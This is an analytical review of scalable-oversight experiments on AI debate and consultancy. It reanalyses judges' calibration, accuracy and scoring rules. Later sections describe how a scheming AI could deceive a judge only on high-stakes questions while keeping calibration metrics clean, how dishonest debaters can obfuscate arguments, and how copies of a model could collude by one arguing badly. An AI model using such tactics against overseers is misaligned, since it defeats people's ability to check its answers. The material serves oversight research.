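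A June 2026 update by Elasky and colleagues added mathematics and found gains in five of eight combinations of models and subject. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time. Questions that mislead the critic are probably harder for the judge too, so the gap overstates how much the judge deferred. But a judge that usually adopts the critic's view should be little more confident than the critic's record supports, and because these judges gave verdicts without confidence, it is unclear whether they allowed for that.

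A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 could favour debate without any real improvement, because judges can score higher just by giving "correct" and "incorrect" more evenly. The concern is reasonable, since if half of the solutions are right, a judge who guesses "correct" 90% of the time scores about 0.40 and one who flips a coin scores 0.50, though both have 50% accuracy. Elasky and colleagues replied that this effect could explain only about 0.01 of the gain for the larger Qwen pair on code. They also reported that plain accuracy rose by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five successful combinations. These gains were smaller than those in macro-F1 but still statistically significant.

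### Model judges with an opinion

Carro and colleagues tested model judges on the same 100 pairs of science statements they had used with people, and recorded the confidence each judge wrote down before and after each session. Without special instructions, the models started at 84% to 93% accuracy because they already knew many of the facts. The table shows the judges' results after debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The last column is calculated from the others, and a positive number means overconfidence.

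| Judge | Accuracy before and after | Average confidence before and after | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 86.0 → 84.7 | +0.8 → +5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.5 → 89.8 | +3.1 → +5.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 87.2 → 87.1 | +2.4 → −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 94.6 → 95.4 | +2.8 → +4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 96.1 → 96.9 | +3.1 → +0.9 |

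No model's average confidence moved by more than 1.4 points, but accuracy moved by as much as six. The three models that lost accuracy after debates therefore became more overconfident. Of the two that gained accuracy, Gemini 3 Flash became less overconfident, and GPT-5.2 went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Each row covers about 200 verdicts on 100 pairs of statements, so gaps of three or four points could be due to chance. Consultancy affected Claude Sonnet 4 much as debate did, leaving accuracy at 76.6% and average confidence at 81.5.

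To get more judges who started out wrong, Carro and colleagues put a general belief in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Half of the judges received a true belief, such as that supersonic aircraft exist, and half received a false one. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the results were:

| Belief given to the judge | Protocol | Accuracy before and after | Average confidence before and after |
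|---|---|---|---|
| True | Consultancy | 92.0% → 75.0% | 86.6 → 80.1 |
| True | Debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 86.6 → 82.2 |
| False | Consultancy | 11.0% → 21.0% | 82.8 → 77.3 |
| False | Debate | 13.1% → 8.1% | 82.8 → 79.9 |

Consultancy moved both groups towards 50% accuracy, as expected if judges defer to the consultant. Debate moved each group slightly further towards the belief it had been given, though these shifts are small enough to be chance. In contrast, people with a false general belief moved away from it after debate and made the largest gains. Unlike Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false belief also became more accurate after debates, going from 3.5% to 20.2%.

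Claude's average confidence fell in all eight conditions that Carro and colleagues tested, by between 1.4 and 6.5 points. It fell among judges with a false belief whose accuracy nearly doubled after consultancies, and among judges with a true belief who became more accurate after debates. People's confidence had risen after both protocols. The starting points may explain some of this contrast, since people began at around 57 and had more room to rise than Claude, which began above 80. Still, because Claude's confidence fell whether judges improved or got worse, an overseer could not use the fall to tell which had happened.

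A more detailed analysis used panels of three or seven model judges, most of them copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and examined their answers after a debate but before they discussed it. Among judges with a true belief, the type-2 AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.89, which would normally indicate excellent discrimination. Among judges with a false belief, it was between 0.10 and 0.37. A value below 0.5 means that judges tend to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so an overseer who kept only the most confident verdicts from these judges would tend to lower accuracy.

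Both results have the same cause. The judges were more confident in answers that fitted the belief they had been given, and for judges with a true belief those answers were usually right. When Carro and colleagues separated the two effects statistically, agreement with the belief added 10.0 points of confidence and being right added only 3.5. An overseer who doesn't know which of a judge's beliefs are true can't tell whether its high confidence is a sign that the answer is right or wrong.

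These beliefs differ somewhat from a person's. The prompt told judges to answer from an assigned perspective but also to change their position if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory. A judge that kept a false belief may only have been following the prompt. Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, gave model judges human-like personas for the COVID-19 claims and found them more accurate than both people and models without personas. Carro and colleagues suggest that the beliefs in their own prompts may have overridden more of the models' knowledge than those personas did.

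Small open models tended to favor the argument they read first. With no belief in its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B the figures were 68% and 27%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Carro and colleagues tested with beliefs in its prompt, did not show this order effect. Gemma's average confidence stayed above 93 in every condition, even where its accuracy fell below 30%.

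### People and models in the same room

Carro and colleagues also had one person and two model judges read a debate and then discuss it in a chat room. One model's prompt contained the true general belief and the other's contained the false one. All three judges answered before the debate, after it and after the discussion.

| Judge | Accuracy at the start and end | Average confidence at the end |
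|---|---|---|
| People with a true general belief | 65% → 70% | 79 |
| People with a false general belief | 33% → 42% | 73 |
| Models with a true general belief | 84% → 88% | 84 to 89 |
| Models with a false general belief | 22% → 24% | 84 to 89 |

The models' confidence stayed between 84 and 89 at every stage in both groups. Models given a false belief finished with confidence at least 60 points above their accuracy. For people with a false belief, the gap was about 31 points.

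Carro and colleagues describe human confidence as rising with accuracy, which is true on average but overstates how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy. Confidence rose by about 13 points in both groups, while accuracy rose by only five to eight points, and none of the accuracy gains was statistically significant. People who started with a true belief finished 29 points more accurate than people who started with a false one, but only five points more confident. Human judges' confidence therefore distinguished these two groups slightly better than the models' confidence did, but an overseer could not have relied on either to identify the judges who had started with a false belief.

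## How much of the calibration gain is accuracy, scale or noise

Michael et al., Khan et al. and Rahman et al. all report that people were better calibrated after debates than after consultancies. Their evidence is Brier scores, ECE and reliability curves, all of which can improve without better calibration. A Brier score falls when judges get more answers right, ECE tends to fall as the sample grows, and the shape of a reliability curve depends partly on the scale judges had to use.

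Accuracy accounts for between 30% and 70% of debate's Brier advantage in the COVID-19 experiment and about two thirds of its log score advantage in the New York experiment, where the difference in ECE could be due to chance. The papers publish the averages used for these estimates and the other reanalyses below, but do not make the calculations.

### Splitting the Brier score

Take all the judgments that a judge made at one confidence level P, and let f be the share that were right. Each right answer adds (1 − P)² to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds P², so the average for the group is:

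f × (1 − P)² + (1 − f) × P² = (P − f)² + f × (1 − f)

Here (P − f)² is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, and f × (1 − f) is what the judge would have scored by saying f instead of P. Now average over all the confidence levels. The average of f is the judge's overall accuracy, a, so the average of f × (1 − f) equals a × (1 − a) minus the variance of f. This gives:

Brier = calibration term − resolution term + a(1 − a)

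The calibration term is the average of (P − f)² and is zero for a perfectly calibrated judge. The resolution term, the average of (f − a)², measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, and so reflects discrimination. The last term depends only on accuracy, and is 0.25 for a judge who is right half the time and 0.09 for one who is right 90% of the time.

Allan Murphy published this split in 1973 for weather forecasts. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* showed that it amounts to comparing three sets of forecasts: the original forecasts, the same forecasts after recalibration, and a constant forecast equal to the average outcome. For a judge, the constant forecast means stating the judge's overall accuracy, a, every time, which gives a Brier score of exactly a(1 − a). The table applies the split to the three invented judges from the first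 section, each of whom was right seven times out of ten.

| Judge | Calibration term | Resolution term | a(1 − a) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judgments | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.210 | 0.212 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 95% when right, 85% when wrong | 0.219 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.219 |

Published averages are enough to calculate the calibration term minus the resolution term. Separating the two requires the individual judgments, and the result can still be misleading. If every judgment has a slightly different confidence, each group contains one judgment and f is always 0 or 1. Recalibration then appears to give a perfect score, even for a judge who was guessing. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* points out more generally that an empirical split overstates what recalibration could achieve. Grouping similar confidences into bins reduces this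 problem, but the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the original score.

### The COVID-19 scores

Rahman and colleagues take the gap of 0.104 between judges' Brier scores after consultancies and after debates as evidence that judges are better calibrated after debates. But judges were also right more often after debates (70.1%) than after consultancies (60.0%). If their stated confidence had always equaled these accuracy rates, they would have scored 0.210 after debates and 0.240 after consultancies. The difference in accuracy would therefore produce 0.030 of the gap even if judges were perfectly calibrated under both protocols.

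The last column below is the calibration term minus the resolution term.

| Judgments | Brier score | a(1 − a) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| After debate | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before consultancy | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| After consultancy | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

All four differences are positive, so in each case judges did worse than if they had always stated their own accuracy as their confidence. Because the resolution term can't be negative, the calibration term was at least 0.021 after debates and 0.095 after consultancies. The square roots of these figures give a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of at least 15 points after debates and 31 points after consultancies.

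Most of the gap between debate and consultancy arose because judges' calibration worsened during consultancy. Relative to judges' starting scores, the difference in the last column fell by 0.018 over the debates and rose by 0.066 over the consultancies. Judges' Brier scores improved by 0.041 in the debates, and more than half of that (0.023) came from accuracy. Debate therefore improved calibration only modestly over judges' own first answers, though the improvement looks large compared with consultancy.

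The figure of 0.030 is also the smallest plausible estimate of what accuracy contributed, because it assumes that judges adjust their confidence perfectly when they become more accurate. If judges had instead said 75% every time, whatever the protocol, they would have scored 0.212 after debates and 0.262 after consultancies, a gap of 0.050. If they had always said 85%, the scores would have been 0.232 and 0.302, a gap of 0.071. Up to seven tenths of the published gap could therefore appear without any difference in reported confidence. The rest suggests that confidence did differ, which fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that mainstream judges who stayed wrong became more confident after consultancies than after debates.

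Khan and colleagues similarly treat the lower Brier scores under debate in their experiment as a sign of better calibration. Their judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. Perfectly calibrated judges with no discrimination, who gave every answer the same confidence, would have scored 0.106 and 0.172, so the difference in accuracy alone would have produced a gap of 0.066. Discrimination contributed little to the debate score, because splitting the static debates at 75% confidence gives a resolution term of only about 0.007, although the full nine-step scale would give somewhat more.

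### The New York log scores

The log score has the same kind of split, and *Kullback–Leibler Divergence as a Forecast Skill Score* derives its three components. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the result to proper scores in general. The benchmark is again a judge who always states their own accuracy, a, and whose average log score is a × log₂(a) + (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a).

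The scores that Michael and colleagues publish include a deduction for length, which has to be added back first. In the scoring formula, the deduction is 0.05 for each time the judge chose to continue, while in an appendix it is 0.05 for each turn of the debate. These are probably equivalent, because the judge takes a turn before anyone has spoken and so has to continue once to hear even one round.

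The information that judges gained supports this reading. In human debates they gained 0.09 bits per round over an average of 2.7 rounds, or about 0.24 bits. A judge at 50% scores −1, so this gain raises the score to −0.76. Adding back 0.05 for each of the 2.7 rounds to the published score of −0.89 also gives −0.76. The two methods agree to within 0.01 for both AI conditions, but for human consultancy they give −0.96 and −1.04. The published information gain may be an average of each session's rate, which would explain a mismatch when sessions differ in length. If the first round had no deduction, every score without the deduction would be 0.05 lower, and the gaps between conditions would stay the same.

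| Condition | Published score | Without the deduction | Judge who always states own accuracy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | −0.89 | −0.76 | −0.63 | 0.12 |
| Human consultancy | −1.24 | −1.04 | −0.83 | 0.21 |
| AI debate | −1.20 | −1.01 | −0.76 | 0.25 |
| AI consultancy | −1.16 | −0.95 | −0.72 | 0.23 |

The shortfalls use unrounded figures. Judges of human consultancies were right 74% of the time but scored slightly worse than someone who always says 50%, because they lost so much on confident mistakes. Only judges of human debates scored clearly better than that baseline.

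Human debate scored about 0.28 bits higher than human consultancy, of which 0.19 comes from accuracy and 0.09 from calibration and discrimination together. A wrong verdict at 99% confidence scores 3.3 bits lower than a wrong verdict at 90%, which lowers the average over 96 consultancies by 0.035 bits, so three such verdicts would be enough to produce the whole 0.09. With GPT-4 as the advocate, the shortfall from calibration and discrimination was slightly larger in debate than in consultancy, so these scores show no gain in calibration from AI debate.

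### Why easier questions make judges look less overconfident

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern they call the hard–easy effect. In studies with two-answer general knowledge questions, people switch from overconfidence to underconfidence at about 75% accuracy.

The effect appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. In the extreme case, a judge's average confidence stays at 75% however hard the questions are. The table shows how overconfident that judge would be at the accuracies in the three experiments with human judges. Negative numbers mean underconfidence.

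| Experiment | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | +15 points | +5 points |
| Michael and colleagues, human advocates | +1 point | −9 points |
| Khan and colleagues | −3 points | −13 points |

Debate makes this judge about ten points less overconfident in every experiment, although its confidence never changes. The judge's results roughly match the published curves, which show overconfidence in the COVID-19 experiment, where accuracy was lowest, and underconfidence in Khan and colleagues' debates, where accuracy was highest. But lower overconfidence doesn't always mean better calibration. The imaginary judge's confidence is further from its accuracy after Khan and colleagues' debates than after their consultancies.

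Some psychologists attribute the effect to how people think, for example to a habit of searching memory for evidence that supports the answer they prefer. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that most of it is a statistical artefact with three sources.

- People make errors when they turn a feeling of confidence into a number. Near 100% these errors can only push the number down, and near 50% they can only push it up.
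- Overconfidence is calculated by subtracting accuracy, so luck in accuracy affects both. Juslin and colleagues imagine four groups who are all truly 75% accurate and 75% confident. If chance gives them measured accuracies of 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%, the luckier groups look underconfident by 5 points and the others overconfident by 5.
- Confidence and accuracy are only loosely correlated across people or topics, so a group with unusually low accuracy will usually have confidence nearer the average.

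Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies with two-answer questions and found that the hard-easy effect nearly disappeared after controlling for the limits of the scale and the subtraction of accuracy from confidence. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) worked out mathematically when the effect must appear and concluded that judges of every type show it in almost all cases. If so, finding the effect in an experiment reveals little about how the judges think.

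Both sides of the dispute accept that overconfidence usually falls as accuracy rises, and for debate this matters more than the dispute itself. Anything that made the questions easier, such as longer quotations from the story, would probably reduce overconfidence too. A fall in overconfidence after debates is therefore weak evidence that hearing opposing arguments teaches judges when to doubt themselves. None of the experiments compares debate and consultancy at equal accuracy, which would separate this effect from that of higher accuracy.

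Because overconfidence is measured as confidence minus accuracy, the accuracy gain and the calibration gain are not independent findings. In the New York experiment, the standard errors on accuracy are about 3 points for human debate and 4.5 points for human consultancy. If the consultancy judges scored 4.5 points below their usual accuracy by chance, they would also look 4.5 points more overconfident.

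Errors in reporting confidence may explain part of the shape of the New York reliability curves. Suppose a judge has good reason to be 90% sure, but carelessly writes 80%, 90% or 99% equally often. Answers marked 80% and answers marked 99% will both be right 90% of the time. The judge will look overconfident at the top and underconfident lower down, though average confidence is almost exactly right. Judges of human debates showed this pattern. Judges of human consultancies were overconfident in both ranges, and reporting errors can't easily explain that.

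The choice of questions also matters. Juslin and colleagues found that people looked more overconfident on questions picked by experimenters than on a representative sample from the same subject, and that difficulty alone didn't explain the difference. Debate experimenters also pick their questions. The questions about stories were ones that most hurried readers had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then the experimenters filtered the COVID-19 claims, keeping those that had a plausible wrong version and on which people's existing beliefs might sway their judgment. Judges may be less overconfident on the questions an overseer ordinarily has to settle.

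### Noise in the calibration error

The New York ECE figures, 0.11 for human debate and 0.17 for human consultancy, would not be zero even if the judges were perfectly calibrated. When a bin holds n judgments and the true accuracy in it is f, the observed accuracy typically misses f by about:

0.8 × √(f × (1 − f) / n)

With 31 judgments and a true accuracy of 85%, the typical miss is about five points. ECE averages these misses without letting them cancel.

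Suppose perfectly calibrated judges spread their verdicts evenly over five bins, from 50–60% to 90–100%. Their expected ECE would be about 0.06 with 154 verdicts, as in human debate, and about 0.07 with 96, as in human consultancy. Real verdicts probably cluster in fewer bins, which would lower both figures somewhat.

The problem is well known in machine learning. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 predictions each time and 15 bins of equal width. The measured ECE was regularly large, although the true error was zero. They also found that bins of equal width, which Michael and colleagues used, give more bias than bins containing equal numbers of predictions.

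*V-ECE* (2026) attributes the bias in ECE to using the same data twice, once to estimate the accuracy in each bin and again to measure how far confidence is from it. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) proves that, on average, ECE is at least as large as the true calibration error of the binned confidences. With wide bins, though, ECE may still be lower than the true error of the unbinned confidences.

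The bias also depends on accuracy, which the experiments compare. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the bias for a version of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. For models that are right at least half the time, higher accuracy reduces the bias. Human debate had higher accuracy and a larger sample than consultancy, so its ECE would tend to be lower even if judges were equally well calibrated under both.

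Subtracting 0.06 from 0.11 would overcorrect for bias, because the bias shrinks as the true error grows. If judges of human debates were ten points off in every bin, their expected ECE would be only about 0.105. Random variation is a bigger problem. With verdicts spread evenly over five bins, the standard errors are about 0.03 for debate and 0.04 for consultancy, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.05. The observed difference of 0.06 may be real, but it is hardly distinguishable from zero in an experiment this small.

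### Judgments that are not independent

These error estimates assume that verdicts are independent, which is not quite true in any of the experiments. The New York experiment used several questions from each story and ran more than one session on some questions. The same people also judged many sessions, and the participants changed between spring and summer. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this and found that verdicts on the same story or question varied about as much as verdicts in general, so neither seemed to determine the outcome. But there were fewer than two debates per question on average, so their check could have missed all but strong effects. It also covered only accuracy, not calibration.

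Judges probably differ more in how confident they tend to be than in how accurate they are. A judge who finishes every session at 99% will place all their verdicts in the top bin, so all their errors will lower that bin's accuracy.

In the COVID-19 experiment, 51 people judged the 448 debates and 68 people judged the 448 consultancies, all on the same 121 claims. If scores from the same judge have a correlation of 0.1, the debates carry about as much information as 250 independent ones and the consultancies as much as 290. The standard error of the Brier gap is then roughly 0.03, so the published gap of 0.104 is too large to be chance. Reusing claims adds some uncertainty, since a claim that one judge gets wrong is likely to be one that others get wrong. Rahman and colleagues' statistical models allow for differences between judges but not between claims.

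The New York reliability curves are also harder to interpret because they include the probabilities from every turn. The 154 human debates yield more than 400 points, but a judge who stays at 70% on the wrong answer for three rounds supplies three points from one mistake. Long sessions also count more than short ones, and judges tend to continue when they are confused. If the plotted points include the probabilities judges gave before anyone spoke, these opening guesses make up about 27% of the human debate points and 20% of the human consultancy points. They are almost automatically well calibrated, since nearly all of them are close to 50%.

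### Caps, sliders and hedging

Khan and colleagues' 95% cap on confidence improves overconfident judges' scores without changing what they believe. The most confident verdicts in human debates in New York were right 88% of the time. A judge with that accuracy who always says 99% would get an average log score of −0.81, which would rise to −0.58 if the interface lowered each answer to 95%. Saying 99% gives a better log score than saying 95% only if the judge is right more than about 97.5% of the time.

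Khan and colleagues' judges had a cap on their confidence and could not report an even split, so their calibration is not directly comparable with that of judges who could report anything from 50% to 99%. Comparing debate with consultancy within the experiment is safer because both used the same scale, although the cap affects whichever protocol makes judges more certain.

Rahman and colleagues' slider from 0 to 100 raises a different problem, because its ratings may not be probabilities. If they are, a judge who says "true" with a confidence of 20 believes that "false" is four times as likely, which almost nobody would mean. Many people probably use 0 to mean "I'm guessing". In that case, a rating of 20 corresponds to a probability of 60%, and a rating of 70 corresponds to 85%.

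The Brier scores depend heavily on how the ratings are interpreted. A wrong answer rated 70 adds 0.49 to the Brier sum if the rating is a probability, and 0.72 if 0 means a guess, with a 50% chance of being right. A right answer rated 20 adds 0.64 if the rating is a probability, and 0.16 if 0 means a guess. Rescaling could therefore widen or narrow the gap between debate and consultancy, depending on how the ratings were distributed.

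In Carro and colleagues' experiment on science topics, if the average ratings are read as probabilities, judges are overconfident by 25 points after consultancies and by 10 after debates on the same question. If a rating of 0 means a guess, the figures are 38 and 26. This change of scale more than doubles overconfidence after debates, but only reduces debate's advantage over consultancy from 14 points to 12.

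Hedging near 50% can also produce good calibration figures. ECE corresponds to the calibration term of the Brier split and leaves out the resolution term and accuracy, so a judge who hedges pays nothing for having learned nothing. Compare a judge who always says 50% with one who always says 95% and is right 84% of the time:

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
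| Always 95% | 84% | 0.11 | 0.147 |

An overseer would much prefer the overconfident judge, who makes about a third as many mistakes. The New York debates between copies of GPT-4 had the lowest ECE of the four conditions, measured over all turns, but the judges' final log score without the deduction was about what they would have scored by always answering 50%.

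## Whether better calibration under debate shows progress in oversight

Part of the calibration gain may survive the corrections for accuracy, scale and noise, but even that part could have little to do with oversight. Researchers study debate because they hope to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors and may try to mislead them, and judges can become better calibrated without getting better at supervising such systems. The experimenters do count calibration in debate's favour. Khan and colleagues list it among their three main findings, and Michael and colleagues describe their judges as "relatively calibrated overall on debates", while warning that they were overconfident at the top of the scale.

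### What a calibrated judge would make possible

An overseer can use a judge's confidence to decide which verdicts to accept, but without an answer key, they can estimate how many of those will be wrong only if the judge is well calibrated. In Khan and colleagues' static debates, verdicts with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time, but the researchers needed an answer key to find this out. An overseer who relied on the judges' stated confidence would have expected more errors and might have rechecked more answers than necessary.

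Calibration would also make failed debates visible. Two able debaters may reach a stalemate, sometimes because one of them wants it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard subclaims. The opponent may know that one of them is false but be unable to find it. A judge who assumes that unrefuted arguments are sound will side with the dishonest debater. A calibrated judge would recognise that the missing refutation proves little here and stay near 50%, so the overseer would know that the debate had failed.

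In the New York debates between copies of GPT-4, judges who heard little useful information often stayed near 50% confidence, but judges' final verdicts were no better calibrated after these debates than after consultancies.

In training, a calibrated probability provides more information than a verdict alone. If the judge only names a winner, a debater who makes the judge 55% confident in its answer gets the same reward as one who makes the judge 95% confident, and has no reason to improve a case that already wins. Rewarding debaters according to the judge's confidence gives them a reason to keep improving it, provided the confidence reflects the evidence.

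*Open consultancy* questions in its discussion whether calibration matters much compared with an accurate yes-or-no answer. That doubt is justified if the overseer has to accept every verdict. Calibration is useful only if the overseer can do something other than accept a doubtful answer, such as pay for an expert's opinion.

### A baseline that has to lie half the time

In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael calls consultancy the stand-in for RLHF, but Roger objects that it is too weak a baseline. In half of the sessions, the judge hears an unopposed case for a wrong answer, which no sensible developer would arrange. Debate may therefore look good mainly because consultancy is so bad. The COVID-19 results fit this explanation, since most of the gap in Brier scores came from judges' calibration worsening during the consultancies.

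Roger's post includes a toy example in which the judge is well calibrated but the expert's quotations are rarely useful. The expert must quote from a text to support an answer. The judge reads only Spanish, which the expert doesn't know, and few of the texts are in Spanish. A Spanish quotation for the right answer makes the judge certain, and any other quotation leaves the judge at 50% confidence.

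Suppose that after a debate the judge is certain in a few cases and always right in those, and says 50% in the rest and is right half the time. This judge is perfectly calibrated but only slightly more accurate than someone guessing. An open consultant, who chooses which answer to defend, gets the highest reward by always defending the right one, in case the text turns out to be in Spanish, which the judge can read. The consultant's answers are then always right, although the judge usually gives them only 50%. Anyone choosing between the two protocols by calibration would pick debate and get about half of the answers wrong. The example assumes that a wrong answer is never easier to argue for than the right one, which is uncertain when the AI is a capable deceiver.

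One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments replied that the even split was only meant for comparing methods. The researcher said open consultancy should be compared with open debate, where training also teaches the debater to pick the answer more likely to win. The researcher added that overseers might focus their checks on cases where a model tends to err, and that the chance of a right answer in those cases may be closer to half.

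*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) avoids some of this dispute by measuring the agent score difference, which is how much more a mechanism rewards an agent for telling the truth than for deceiving. If an agent's score is whether it wins the session, the difference can be calculated from the earlier results. In the New York debates between people, the honest side won 84% of the time and the dishonest side 16%, a difference of 68 percentage points. Honest consultants won about 88% of their sessions and dishonest ones 40%, a difference of about 48 points.

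Scored this way, the difference adds no information beyond accuracy at an even split of honest and dishonest advisers, because it equals twice that accuracy minus one. But the difference doesn't change when advisers become honest more often, as long as judges respond to each kind of adviser as before. ECE does change, because the same judge can be overconfident with one mix of advisers and underconfident with another.

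### Questions chosen for their clear answers

Every experiment with human judges needed questions with known answers, and Khan and colleagues kept only unambiguous ones. Overseers will also face questions without an agreed answer, such as whether a summary is fair or a research plan is sound. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models through debate on mathematics problems. They warn that on questions without an agreed answer, it may be much harder for a model judge to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones.

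The filter is reasonable because measuring calibration requires knowing the answers, and a wrong answer key makes good judges look overconfident, as may have happened in New York. But filtering also removes the cases in which debate is supposed to fail visibly. Every question in the hidden-text experiments had an answer that the text supported, so they didn't test whether judges report 50% when the text leaves the answer open. Khan and colleagues' interface didn't allow judges to report 50% at all. An experimenter could test this by adding questions that careful readers had marked as unanswerable.

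### Confident errors disappear into the average

A deceptive system could mislead a judge without harming the judge's overall calibration. It could answer honestly nearly always and deceive the judge only where a mistake matters, for instance about a security flaw in a program.

Suppose that a judge gives 1,000 verdicts. In 300 of them the judge is 99% confident, and 297 of these are right. Another 680 have lower confidence and are perfectly calibrated. In the remaining 20, the system persuades the judge of a falsehood at 99% confidence. The judge is then right in 297 of the 320 most confident verdicts, or 93%. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 6 points in that bin, but the bin holds only about a third of the verdicts, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is about 0.02. In an experiment with a few hundred verdicts, chance alone would produce a larger ECE even if the judge were perfectly calibrated.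 An overseer who looked only at the ECE would therefore see a well-calibrated judge, although every one of the system's deceptions had succeeded.

Supporters of debate can answer that one debater in every session already argues for the wrong answer, as in the experiment where Khan and colleagues' judges reached their 94%. But the experimenters chose the questions and the sides, so the debater could not save its efforts for a question on which the judge was weak. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. Their debaters defended assigned statements, so the results show how debate performs on average, not on the false claims an adversary would pick.

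The two debaters might also cooperate. Roger notes that if a few bad decisions are enough to cause a catastrophe, copies of a scheming model could make the side they prefer win by having the other argue badly. Training would eventually remove this behavior, since the losing copy gets less reward, but perhaps too late. The judge would hear one strong case and one weak one, and would report high confidence for what look like good reasons.

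### Paying debaters to raise confidence

In New York, leaderboards also scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer. In training, that kind of score becomes the reward, so debaters try to raise the judge's confidence, which researchers also check for calibration. Calibration measured before training may therefore not hold afterwards.

Debate has a safeguard that consultancy lacks, because a judge who becomes more confident in one side becomes less confident in the other. Arnesen and colleagues found signs that this safeguard works. Their models learned to use more evidence from the text as debate training went on, and the researchers suggest that an opposing argument in the same transcript discourages a model from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against the average debater in their sample,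 so training made it more persuasive.

However, having debaters oppose each other doesn't guarantee calibration. Under the New York scoring rule, a dishonest debater scores −4.3 if the judge puts 95% on the truth. If the debater confuses the judge enough to lower that to 70%, the score improves to −1.7, even though the verdict is the same. The rule therefore strongly rewards sowing doubt, and a judge exposed to a lot of it could become underconfident about true answers. Radhakrishnan's logit reward has the opposite fault, since it rewards debaters most for making a nearly convinced judge more certain.

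### Stronger advocates

Khan and colleagues tested whether debate improves as debaters get better at persuading. They measured persuasiveness by how often a judge sided with a debater, which requires no answer key. Twenty debaters, built from four language models, competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo. For some debaters, the system wrote several drafts and kept the most persuasive, while for others it revised a draft using critiques. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

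Debaters won more often when defending the right answer than the wrong one, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. When copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was right more often if the model was more persuasive. The pattern held for judge models that had not helped select the arguments. These results support the assumption behind debate that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for questions about a text that both debaters can quote.

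In consultancy, by contrast, the consultant's wrong answers gained relative to its right ones as its drafts became more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy fell. Some of this decline is arithmetic, because a consultant that always won would leave the judge at 50% accuracy. Debates between copies of the same model don't have this limit, because each copy wins half the time however persuasive it is.

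Roger interprets the same results more favourably to advisers, because consultants were still more convincing when arguing for the correct answer after this optimisation. On his reading, most of consultancy's low accuracy comes from noise in the judge's decisions, which open consultancy would largely avoid.

All of these results concern accuracy, not calibration. They also come from model judges, and there is less evidence about human judges. In Khan and colleagues' separate test with weaker advocates, human judges' accuracy depended less on whether the consultant was right, as one would expect if weaker models are less able to persuade judges of a false answer. Michael and colleagues found the same divergence, with judges doing better in debate and worse in consultancy when the advocates were people instead of GPT-4.

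The New York experiment is also one of the few to measure calibration at two levels of advocate skill. With the more skilled human advocates, ECE was lower in debate and unchanged in consultancy. That favours debate, but the improvement is only about the size of its standard error, and the rise in accuracy could account for some of it.

### Training against a fixed judge

Selecting persuasive drafts is a mild test, because the system can only choose among arguments that the model would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning can teach a model tactics that it hardly ever used before. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues studied this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge supplies the reward that people supply in RLHF. This training can lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

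Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, a generator writes a solution and the judge decides whether its final answer is right. This is a training version of open consultancy, so it answers Roger's objection to a consultant who is forced to lie. In the debate version, a critic argues against the solution before the judge decides. One model plays both generator and critic, and the judge votes eight times on each solution. The generator's reward is the share of votes for its solution, and the critic's reward is the remaining share.

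| Training method | Peak accuracy of the generator on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic answer checker | 77.3% |

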